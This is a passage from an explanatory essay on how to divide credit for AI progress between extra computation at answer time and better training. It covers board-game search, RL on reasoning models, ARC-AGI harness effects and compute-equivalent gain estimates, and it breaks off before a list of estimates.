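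| Training | Time per move | Total for 1,000 moves | Total for 100,000 moves | Total for 1 million moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GPU-hours | 1 second | 1,000 | 1,028 | 1,278 |
| 100 GPU-hours | 15 seconds | 104 | 517 | 4,267 |
| 10 GPU-hours | 225 seconds | 73 | 6,260 | 62,510 |

The totals are in GPU-hours. The program with the least training has the lowest total for a short match, and the one with the most training has the lowest total for a website that serves a million moves. All three programs are equally strong, but someone who looked only at the hardware used in play would credit knowledge for the strength of the program that uses the least and search for the strength of the one that uses the most.

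Jones was surprised that so little extra search could replace so much training. In the example, 14 more seconds of search per move replace 900 GPU-hours of training. He argues that search during play has to improve only one decision, while training has to improve play in every position that might arise.

The exchange rate is less general than it looks. It comes from one game, with small networks and searches of at most 512 positions, so the 225-fold increase in the table is close to the largest his data can support. More training can also replace search only down to one position a move, the least a program can search. Training used searches of 64 positions a move, so the experiment compares search before the game with search during it, rather than search with knowledge from another source.

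The Elo gain from doubling search in one game does not carry over to others. In Hex, a doubling was worth about 128 points, if 15 times as much search replaces 500 points' worth of training. In chess, going from Leela's policy network alone to 400 simulations gave about 66 points a doubling in Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, and AlphaZero gained only 11 to 16 points a doubling in its long games against Stockfish. Draws explain part of the difference, since Hex has none and 84 per cent of AlphaZero's games were drawn.

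*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that other researchers found a similar relation between training compute and rating in the board games Connect Four and Pentago. That supports Jones's finding about training compute, but it does not test the rate at which he found that training compute and search can replace each other. His rate is no guide to how much training compute longer thinking could replace in a language model, because a language model usually has no exact rules for simulating what follows from each step.

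## Reasoning models: separating longer thinking from better training

The first reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, did far better than earlier language models on hard problems in mathematics and programming. Their developers trained them in a new way, and the models also used much more computation on each answer. Because both changes came at once, a higher score does not show which of them produced it. The same problem arose in computer chess whenever a program got a new evaluation function and a faster computer in the same year.

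### How developers make a reasoning model

A developer first pretrains a model, called the base model, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Some developers then fine-tune it on example answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model tries problems and a program checks its answers, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against tests. The model receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

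A common algorithm for this, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to the same problem. It compares the reward r of each answer with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

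Epoch AI, a research institute, notes that the original GPT-4 gained little from being asked to think for longer. R1 learned during RL to write long chains of thought that improved with length, although its developers rewarded only the final answer. RL used little compute at first. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1-Zero, the version of R1 trained by RL alone, took 100,000 GPU-hours of RL, or 3.75 per cent of its pretraining compute. It also reports that RL compute then rose more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and by a similar factor from xAI's Grok-3 to Grok-4.

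The finished model writes a chain of thought before its answer. Developers often let users set how much it thinks, from none to a maximum.

### A method or an axis

One reading of this history is that developers found a new method, RL on checkable answers, that produces a better model. The other is that they found a new place to use compute. Epoch AI describes thinking at runtime as another way to scale compute, alongside pretraining and later training.

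A simple test separates the two. A method raises the score at equal compute, whereas an axis is movement along a curve, where the same model scores higher because it uses more. These invented scores show that one invention can do both:

| Model | 1,000 thinking tokens | 4,000 thinking tokens | 16,000 thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old training | 40% | 42% | 43% |
| New training | 45% | 58% | 72% |

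At 1,000 tokens the new training adds 5 points, so it counts as a method. It also makes longer thinking worthwhile. Using 16 times as many tokens adds 3 points to the old model and 27 to the new one. A developer who makes both changes gains 32 points, 24 of which come only from combining them. Averaging over the two orders in which the changes could be made credits 17 points to training and 15 to thinking, but this division, like Castor's, splits a joint effect by convention.

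A comparison at equal compute also has to count training compute. The amount per answer depends on how often people use the model, as with the Hex programs that Jones trained. R1-Zero's RL took 100,000 GPU-hours, which is about a third of a GPU-second per answer over a billion answers, but a GPU-hour per answer over 100,000.

Researchers have two main ways to vary one factor at a time. They can run a single model at several thinking budgets, which keeps the training fixed, and plot accuracy against tokens used. Or they can give a base model as many attempts as its RL-trained version, which keeps test-time compute roughly fixed.

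### A base model with as many attempts

The best-known experiment of the second kind is by Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on any one attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success on each attempt has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts.

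In mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and LLaMA-3.1-8B, to other developers' RL-trained versions. They used up to 1,024 attempts on some benchmarks and 128 on others, and ran similar tests on programming and image-based problems. The RL-trained models were better on the first attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

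Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves. Omni-MATH consists of olympiad-level problems, and MATH500 of somewhat easier competition problems.

| Model | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| After 150 steps of GRPO | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
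| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

RL more than doubled the first-attempt scores but barely changed the scores at 256 attempts, which then fell with further training. The base model was not ahead on every test. After 150 steps of RL, the trained model was a point ahead on MATH500, and three of the six RL algorithms the team tried scored slightly higher than the base model on Omni-MATH. The drop with longer training is clearer, at 5.2 points, or about 43 of the 821 test problems.

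On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, the base model solved 23 at least once. The RL-trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes a model more likely to produce answers it could already give, an effect usually called sharpening, and that the base model limits what the trained one can do.

A model can get a contest answer right by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would have a 64 per cent chance of hitting any given answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) makes this objection and proposes counting only problems on which at least a set share of a model's attempts are correct. Yue and colleagues had already addressed part of this objection by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. They found at least one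 valid chain of thought from the base model for 24 of 25 questions in GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, and for 5 of 6 in AIME. The programming results don't have this weakness, because a guess will hardly ever pass a full set of tests.

A more practical limitation is that pass@k assumes somebody can recognise the correct answer among the k. A checker can do that for code with tests, but a student with 256 different answers to a geometry problem has not solved it. RL is useful because it makes the first attempt more likely to be correct. By the test of equal compute, RL clearly counts as a method at one attempt, where it raised the MATH500 score from 34.5 to 76.3. At 256 attempts with a perfect checker, it gained nothing, so whether the same training passes the test depends on the number of attempts.

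Yue and colleagues also asked why RL had taken AlphaGo Zero so far beyond its starting point. A language model has vastly more possible outputs than a Go player has moves, so RL from a random start would almost never find a reward. RL therefore has to begin from a pretrained model, and the answers it explores stay close to what that model would have written. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on chains of thought from R1, a stronger model, beat its own base model however many attempts each was allowed. R1 had gone through RL, so part of that gain may come from RL applied to a larger model.

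### Better sampling without training

If RL mostly sharpens a model, it should be possible to sharpen the base model directly. Karan and Du (2025) did this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by sampling whole answers in proportion to p^α, where p is the probability the base model gives an answer and α is 4. This favors answers that already had a high probability.

This differs from the usual method, lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose a model can begin in two ways. The first leads to a single answer with probability 0.4, and the second to two answers with probability 0.3 each. Sharpening each token's choice with a power of 4 favors the second beginning, which has a total probability of 0.6, and the model chooses the first only 16 per cent of the time. Sharpening whole answers with the same power gives the first beginning a weight of 0.4⁴ and the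 second a weight of 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴, so the model chooses the first 61 per cent of the time.

Nobody can calculate p^α for every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate it. The program writes 192 tokens, picks a random earlier point, rewrites everything after it, and then chooses between the old and new versions using a rule that favors the more probable one. After ten attempts, it adds another 192 tokens and repeats the process. The method needs no training or checker, but on average it uses 8.84 times as many tokens as writing the answer once.

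| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO, trained on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH500, GRPO gained 28.9 points over the base model. Lowering the temperature recovered 67 per cent of that gain with no extra sampling, and power sampling recovered 87 per cent. Power sampling also beat GRPO on programming, which GRPO's training did not cover. The comparison on a third model, Phi-3.5-mini, makes power sampling look stronger than it is, because GRPO raised that model's MATH500 score only from 40.0 to 40.6 per cent.

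Karan and Du call the extra resampling a new axis for scaling at inference time, and most of it qualifies as one under the equal-compute test. Their table lacks a useful comparison, a majority vote over nine ordinary answers, which would use about as many tokens and also need no checker.

The RL-trained model did not think for long in this experiment either. GRPO lengthened its answers only from 600 to 671 tokens, so training produced the 28.9 points with hardly any extra computation per answer. The experiment is therefore a clean test of RL as a method, but a poor guide to commercial models that write many thousands of tokens before they answer.

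The measured gain from RL also depends on how researchers test the base model. Karan and Du found that Qwen2.5-7B scored 49.8 per cent on MATH500, while Yue and colleagues found that it scored 34.5 per cent. After GRPO, the same model scored 74.0 per cent in the first paper and 74.4 to 76.3 per cent in the second. RL therefore added 24 points in one paper and about 40 in the other, almost entirely because the starting scores differed. Yue and colleagues deliberately gave the base model no worked examples in its prompt. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a developer's report on a newer base model, found that the quality and length of such examples can change a base model's reasoning score substantially.

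### Problems the base model almost never solves

The replies to Yue and colleagues look for problems that only the RL-trained model can solve. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) distinguishes an efficiency improvement, where both models can solve a problem but the trained one does so more reliably, from a capability expansion, where the base model can't solve it in any number of attempts. Taken literally, capability expansion almost never happens, because a language model gives every string of tokens some probability. In practice, researchers limit the number of attempts and call a capability new if the base model's correct solutions are too rare to appear within that limit.

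Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, set the limit at 1,024 attempts and found that training could raise or lower the score at that limit. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems. Most often, and especially in mathematics, the first-attempt score rose and the score at 1,024 attempts fell. On a planning task called BoxNet, which the base Qwen model rarely solved, the first-attempt score rose from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and the score at 1,024 attempts rose from 34.0 to 51.0 per cent. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training reversed the change on another benchmark, CodeContests.

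They explain both results by a change in how often the model uses the strategies it already has, with no need for new ones. If a model has a one in 10,000 chance of using a correct strategy on each attempt, it will use it at least once in 1,024 attempts about 10 per cent of the time. Training that raises the chance per attempt to one in 1,000 increases that figure to 64 per cent, and training that favors a rival strategy can push it towards zero.

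To check this, they compared 16 answers from each model to each of 240 questions. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL, but 12.7 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16. This is weak evidence that those strategies were new, since a strategy that the base model uses 5 per cent of the time has a 44 per cent chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

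Several other teams report results on one side or the other:

| Work | Task | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What Broke & Why* (2026) | Qwen3-14B, pass@64 | 66.7% | 63.3%, although pass@1 rose by 2.1 points |
| *Beyond Pass@1* (2025) | AIME, up to 1,024 attempts | Behind throughout | Ahead throughout |
| *Beyond Pass@1* | MATH500, up to 1,024 attempts | Ahead at large k | Ahead at small k |
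| *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) | Mazes of 5 or more steps, 512 attempts | 0% | Reaches about 6 steps, up from 2 |
| *KARL* (2026) | Search for information | Best of 16 attempts | Better with the best of 2 |

KARL's result is a large gain in efficiency, but 16 attempts are too few to show that the base model could not find the answers. The mazes are stronger evidence, and so is *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). In its controlled setting, the base model solved none of the hardest problems in 1,024 attempts, but after RL the model reliably solved them within 16. Solving those problems by ordinary steps would have taken more than the 256 tokens allowed, so the model had to find shortcuts. Some shortcuts were valid, but others could be false steps that still earned the reward, which depended only on the final answer.

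The way GRPO learns from groups of answers explains much of the disagreement. The model learns nothing from a group in which every answer fails, so RL can strengthen a rare behavior only if it turns up during training. Cheng and colleagues trained on 512 problems per step, with 16 answers to each, for 200 steps, or 102,400 groups in total. A behavior with a chance of one in 10,000 per answer would succeed in about 164 of those groups, enough to learn from, while one with a chance of one in 10 million would probably never appear. According to *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), whether RL "only sharpens" depends on the expected number of groups that contain a success, which a developer can estimate before training. This finding comes from one artificial setting and one family of algorithms.

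The experiment with physics problems in *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) fits this account. RL rarely taught a model to handle a situation that the base model had never solved in 64 attempts. For seven of eight such situations in one test, none of roughly 8,500 answers earned a reward, and longer training did not help.

Training can also go on too long. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems went from unsolvable to solvable within 256 attempts while others went the opposite way, and that the losses increasingly offset the gains. Updating only on the problems with the lowest success rate raised the number of solvable problems above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes nearly the reverse order: RL first narrows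 what a model can solve, and prolonged training later widens it. Yue and colleagues saw only narrowing over 450 steps, so the outcome probably depends on the training recipe as well as its length.

### The same experiment in chess

In mathematics it is hard to tell what a model would have tried without RL, because the model can choose from too many possible sentences. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, avoided this problem by reproducing the whole training process in chess. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then fine-tuned them to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. They then ran GRPO on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if every move in the solution was correct. The models' reasoning consisted entirely of moves, so the researchers could list every legal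 move in a position and calculate how likely the model was to play it before and after RL.

On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from a probability below 5 per cent into the top three, and sometimes reinforced a wrong move the model already favored. Uniform sharpening fitted these changes only moderately well. RL raised first-attempt scores throughout, but it barely changed scores at 16 attempts except in the smallest models, and further pretraining was often a better use of the same compute.

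RL also changed the search that these models write out. The models wrote more lines, with better moves, but the lines were hardly any deeper, and the models still struggled with continuations of more than five moves. In the terms of the chess dispute, they had learned a selective search. These results show that "sharpening" is too simple a description of what RL does, but they don't refute Yue and colleagues, because a move that goes from a 3 per cent chance to the top three was already available before RL.

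### More reinforcement learning compute

The distinction between a method and an axis also applies within RL, since a developer can improve the recipe or run the same recipe for longer. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to separate the two. They found that a model's score on held-out problems follows a saturating curve:

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the RL compute, R₀ is the score before RL, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute that gives half of the total gain, and B is the steepness. If R₀ is 20 per cent, A is 60 per cent, C_mid is 5,000 GPU-hours and B is 1, the score is 40 per cent after 5,000 hours, 46.7 after 10,000, 52 after 20,000 and 55.6 after 40,000. Each doubling adds less than the one before, as in the matches between copies of Fritz or Houdini.

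A change that only affects C_mid or B gets a model to the same ceiling sooner. Khatri and colleagues put the choice of training problems and the method of averaging rewards mainly in this group. Other changes raise the ceiling itself. Computing the model's final layer in higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent, and a different formula for the updates also raised it considerably. If the fitted ceilings are right, extra compute on the old recipe could not have produced those gains. The team tested their final recipe, ScaleRL, by fitting the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model and extending it to 100,000. The later scores followed the prediction closely.

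That was only one more doubling, and a ceiling is hard to estimate before a run approaches it. Shen and colleagues found that most of their own runs were too short for this, so they fitted a straight line instead, in which each tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same amount:

score = f(pretraining loss) + g × (log₁₀ of RL compute − log₁₀ of a reference amount)

Models with a lower pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, scored higher after RL. The slope g also rose with the amount of pretraining data, so a model that had seen more games gained more from the same RL. Because RL's gain depends partly on pretraining, no single percentage can describe RL's contribution.

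They used this law to calculate the best way to divide a fixed budget. The share for RL grew with the budget, from about 20 per cent for a 50-million-parameter model to 28 per cent for one with 680 million. R1-Zero's share was 3.75 per cent, but the comparison is risky because the chess models are thousands of times smaller and one figure counts GPU-hours while the other counts arithmetic operations. The same general pattern appeared when the team trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematics.

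Two further results make such laws harder to apply. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that a 32-billion-parameter model at first outperformed a 72-billion-parameter one trained with the same compute, because a smaller model completes more training steps. Cheng and colleagues found that curves fitted early in a run predicted later scores more reliably for some mixtures of training problems than for others.

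### ARC-AGI

Scores on the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which consist of puzzles designed to be easy for people and unfamiliar to AI systems, show how hard it is to divide credit between longer thinking and better training. In December 2024 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmarks, tested an early version of o3 on the first one. With 6 attempts per puzzle, the model scored 75.7 per cent. With 1,024 attempts, which used roughly 172 times as much compute, it scored 87.5 per cent.

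The difference between those two scores comes from more compute, at about 1.6 points per doubling. ARC Prize first estimated the cost of the smaller configuration at about $20 a puzzle, which would put the larger one near $3,400, and later revised its estimates upwards. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model without this training, had scored about 5 per cent, but at a much lower cost and without o3's training on the benchmark's public puzzles. The jump from 5 to 75.7 per cent therefore combines the effects of a better method, more compute and some training on those puzzles.

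By 2026 the benchmark had reached its third version, ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games with no instructions. Players are scored on how few actions they need compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for one model at six thinking settings and with two harnesses, which are the software that connects the model to the game. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's earlier reasoning, which users can't see, and condenses a long history when it no longer fits.

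| Thinking setting | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter harness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With the Standard harness, the score rose by 45 points from the low thinking setting to the maximum, as expected if thinking helps, but the cost fell from $38,166 to $26,098. A model that thinks more before each action probably needs fewer actions, so a higher setting can use less compute in total. The setting is therefore a poor measure of total compute, and plots of score against setting should also show cost. The model also did better with no thinking than with a little, so the score doesn't rise steadily with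 the setting.

The Provider Adapter harness gave a higher score at a lower cost at all six settings, so it counts as a method under the equal-compute test. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra with no thinking in this harness beat Astra with maximum thinking in the other by 34 points. This doesn't mean thinking is useless, because scores in the Provider Adapter harness were so close to 100 per cent that thinking could hardly raise them.

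Before Astra's release, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI stood to benefit from a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra also suggest such an effect. Stockfish's developers had similarly objected to the small memory and fixed time per move in the program's first match with AlphaZero.

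Many reports nevertheless set Astra's 99.9 per cent against Sol's 7.8 and credited the new model with the difference. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra had 62.7. To divide the 92 points properly, one needs the fourth combination, Sol with the newer harness on the same non-public games. If the harness tripled Sol's score there too, it would have reached about 22.5 per cent:

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
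|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 22.5% (assumed) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The model accounts for 55 points and the harness for 37 if the model is changed first, but for 77 and 15 if the harness is changed first. The averages are 66 and 26. The model's 66 points still combine several causes, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the new model to work on pretraining, RL and alignment together.

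## Pricing new methods in units of compute

The 66 points credited to GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 and the 29 points that GRPO added to a small model's score on MATH500 are not comparable, because a point does not mean the same thing on both tests. Hippke avoided this problem in chess by asking how much more computation an old program needed to match a new one. AI researchers now do the same for language models, usually with training compute.

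### From a score to a multiple of training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues called the result the compute-equivalent gain: how many times more training compute the old method would need to match the new one. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculate it in four steps:

1. Measure the score s of a model that the old method produces with training compute C.
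2. Measure the score s* after adding the new method at the same training compute.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to reach s*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The third step is the difficult one, since usually nobody has trained the larger model. Researchers instead fit a curve to the models that exist and read C′ off it. On a test marked from 0 to 100 per cent, they often use an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. One simple version is

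s / (1 − s) = (C / C₅₀)^b

where C₅₀ is the compute at which the old method scores 50 per cent and b is the steepness. Rearranging it gives

C′ / C = [ (s* / (1 − s*)) / (s / (1 − s)) ]^(1/b)

Suppose that C₅₀ is 10²⁵ FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation) and b is 0.5. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP then scores 50 per cent, or one right answer for each wrong one. With the new method and the same compute, it scores 75 per cent, or three right answers for each wrong one. The old method would need 3^(1/b) = 3² = 9 times the compute to reach that score, so the gain is 9.

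| Score with the new method | Right answers per wrong answer | Gain if b = 0.5 | Gain if b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 75% | 3 | 9 | 6.2 |
| 90% | 9 | 81 | 39 |
| 95% | 19 | 361 | 135 |

Near the top of the scale, five more points multiply the estimated compute gain more than fourfold, and a slightly steeper curve cuts it by more than half. The curve can also shift over time. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) fitted such curves to about 7,000 saved versions of models from 2022 to 2026. They put the attainable score on MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems, at 54 per cent for 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining. Curves fitted to earlier models predicted later ones well on four of six tests, but in mathematics the attainable score kept rising at the same compute. The same improvement in mathematics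 would therefore equal a different amount of compute on a curve fitted in 2023 than on one fitted in 2026.

Davidson and colleagues took techniques that other researchers had published and estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. Often they could find only a lower limit. For example, Toolformer, a small model that learned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase.

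| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to think step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a second model | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text, then a majority vote | Over 2,000 on two mathematics tests | 10% | Over 64 times |

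The gain doesn't count the extra compute needed for each answer, which is in the last column. A technique that uses 200 times as much compute per answer can therefore have the same gain as one that uses no extra. Davidson and colleagues listed this compute separately for that reason. They also warned that a gain of 5 on one test doesn't make a technique as useful as five times the training compute, which usually helps on many tasks.

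### Epoch AI's estimate for reasoning models

In August 2025 Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI applied the method to reasoning models. They fitted a sigmoid relating scores to pretraining compute for OpenAI's GPT models, then estimated how much pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, which they took to be GPT-4o with reasoning training. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much. Training o1 probably took less than 20 per cent more compute than training GPT-4o.

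They repeated the calculation with o3 and other versions of o1, and on MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice contest problems. They also tried Anthropic's Claude models, assuming that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. The estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, a long chain of thought before the answer, so it also allowed a rough division of the credit between training and longer thinking. Ho and Berg divided the gain with extended thinking by the gain without it and found that the two contributed about equally. The contributions multiply, so a tenfold gain would mean about a 3.2-fold gain from each.

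The division is not clean, because even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Extended thinking multiplied its output by another 10 to 20. Ho and Berg warned that both the total gain and the shares depend on how long the model thinks.

Ho and Berg also noted that their curve ignores other improvements in pretraining. If OpenAI's larger GPT models also had better algorithms, the curve overstates the effect of extra compute, which lowers the estimated gain from reasoning. In the invented example, raising b from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers a gain of 9 to 6.2. They also had little data, some of the test questions may have been in the models' training data, and o3 may have started from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. Ho and Berg called the estimates highly uncertain but still thought they were fairly strong evidence of a very large improvement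 on some tests.

The gain also varies with the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its longest thinking budget gained four times as much on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning models did no better than their non-reasoning counterparts on about a tenth of the tests in Epoch AI's collection. They were hardly better at creative writing or at guessing where a photograph was taken. Ho and Berg suspected that reasoning training helps most where a program can check the answer, and such tasks are overrepresented among benchmarks.

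### Who pays for longer answers

The philosopher Toby Ord replied, in a series on AI and compute, that most of the gain comes from the extra tokens, which cost money each time someone uses the model. He used Epoch AI's data to plot the two Claude models' scores against the number of output tokens. With tokens on a logarithmic scale, the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet lay close to a straight line, so each doubling of tokens raised the score by about the same amount. The older model lay slightly below the line. Ord credited that gap, the difference between the models at equal length, to RL and the rest of the gain to longer answers.

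| Test | Points from training, at equal length | Points from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens even without extended thinking, which explains much of the difference between Ord's shares and Epoch AI's even split. On MATH Level 5, the 28 points came from answers up to 30 times as long, or 4.9 doublings, which is 5.7 points per doubling. At that rate, doubling or tripling the tokens adds 6 to 9 points. Ho and Berg's method counts those points as training, which raises training's share from 6 of the 34 points to between 12 and 15, or 34 to 44 per cent. That is not far from half, although Ord counted points and Ho and Berg counted multiples of compute.

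Ord's shares, like Castor's, depend on the order of the changes. He measured what training adds to short answers, where it adds least. Measuring it for longer answers would require Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score with 30 times as many tokens, which his data don't include. If the older model gained nothing from the extra tokens, training would add all 34 points there, and averaging the two orders would credit it with 20 points, or 59 per cent. The older model would probably gain something, for instance from a majority vote among many answers, so the average should fall between 6 and 20 points.

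The data support Ord's claim about cost better than his claim about credit. However much credit training deserves, a user who won't pay for the longer answers misses most of the improvement. Any undisclosed improvement in the base model of Claude 3.7 Sonnet would make RL's share even smaller. But he tested only one pair of models from one company, and he noted that nobody outside the large laboratories could easily check whether further RL changes the proportions.

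More pretraining also raises the cost of every answer, though by less. Developers usually divide extra training compute equally between a larger model and more data, so ten times the compute gives a model about 3.2 times as large, and each token costs about 3.2 times as much. Suppose that an ordinary model takes 1,000 units of compute to train and 1 unit to write a million answers. These are two ways to get a gain of 10:

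| | Training | Per million answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the pretraining | 10,000 | 3.2 |
| Reasoning training and answers 20 times as long | 1,200 | 20 |

The reasoning model uses less total compute up to about 520 million answers, and the larger model uses less after that. A compute-equivalent gain of 10 describes both equally well.

### How fast methods improve

Researchers also use training compute to measure how fast methods improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study from Epoch AI, analysed more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on how well models predicted two standard collections of text. It found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. The 95 per cent range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months.

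Epoch AI reports that a Shapley calculation in the same study attributed 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement to more compute and data, and 5 to 40 per cent to algorithms. Algorithms improved quickly but got the smaller share because compute grew faster. Over the decade, compute grew by a factor of about 10 million, or seven tenfold steps, and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of about 22,000, or 4.3 steps. Algorithms account for 38 per cent of the combined steps.

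The study covered only pretraining, and its statistical model assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill objected that this assumption could bias the result in either direction. For example, if developers with less compute tend to have better methods, extra compute looks less useful than it is, and the estimated share of progress due to algorithms is too high. Ho, who led the study, later wrote for Epoch AI that the true rate of algorithmic progress could be as much as nine times slower, and called the objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

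Later estimates are mostly higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a series of scores on a general index, it picks out the models that reached the score with less training compute than any before them, then fits a line through those models to estimate how fast the required compute fell. The median fall across the scores was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 57-fold, which the title rounds up to 60.

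The slopes behind those figures ranged from 2 to about 30,000 times a year, so a few of them strongly affect the average. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* explains that the estimate concerns catching up, meaning how little compute someone needs to reproduce a capability that already exists. A developer who is catching up can train a small model on the output of a larger one, which a developer at the frontier cannot do. The post's overall guess for catching up was 20 times a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 200.

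It also left out the cost of running the models, and scored reasoning models at their highest thinking setting. In its own check, Qwen3-30B-A3B beat Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. But the newer model cost more to run, because it used many more tokens at a similar price per token. Part of the fall in training compute therefore came from moving compute from training to use, which is what Ord had objected to in the estimate for reasoning.

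*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a similar direct comparison as a check on a statistical model, after combining many tests into one scale. These are the main estimates, mostly as Ho collected them:

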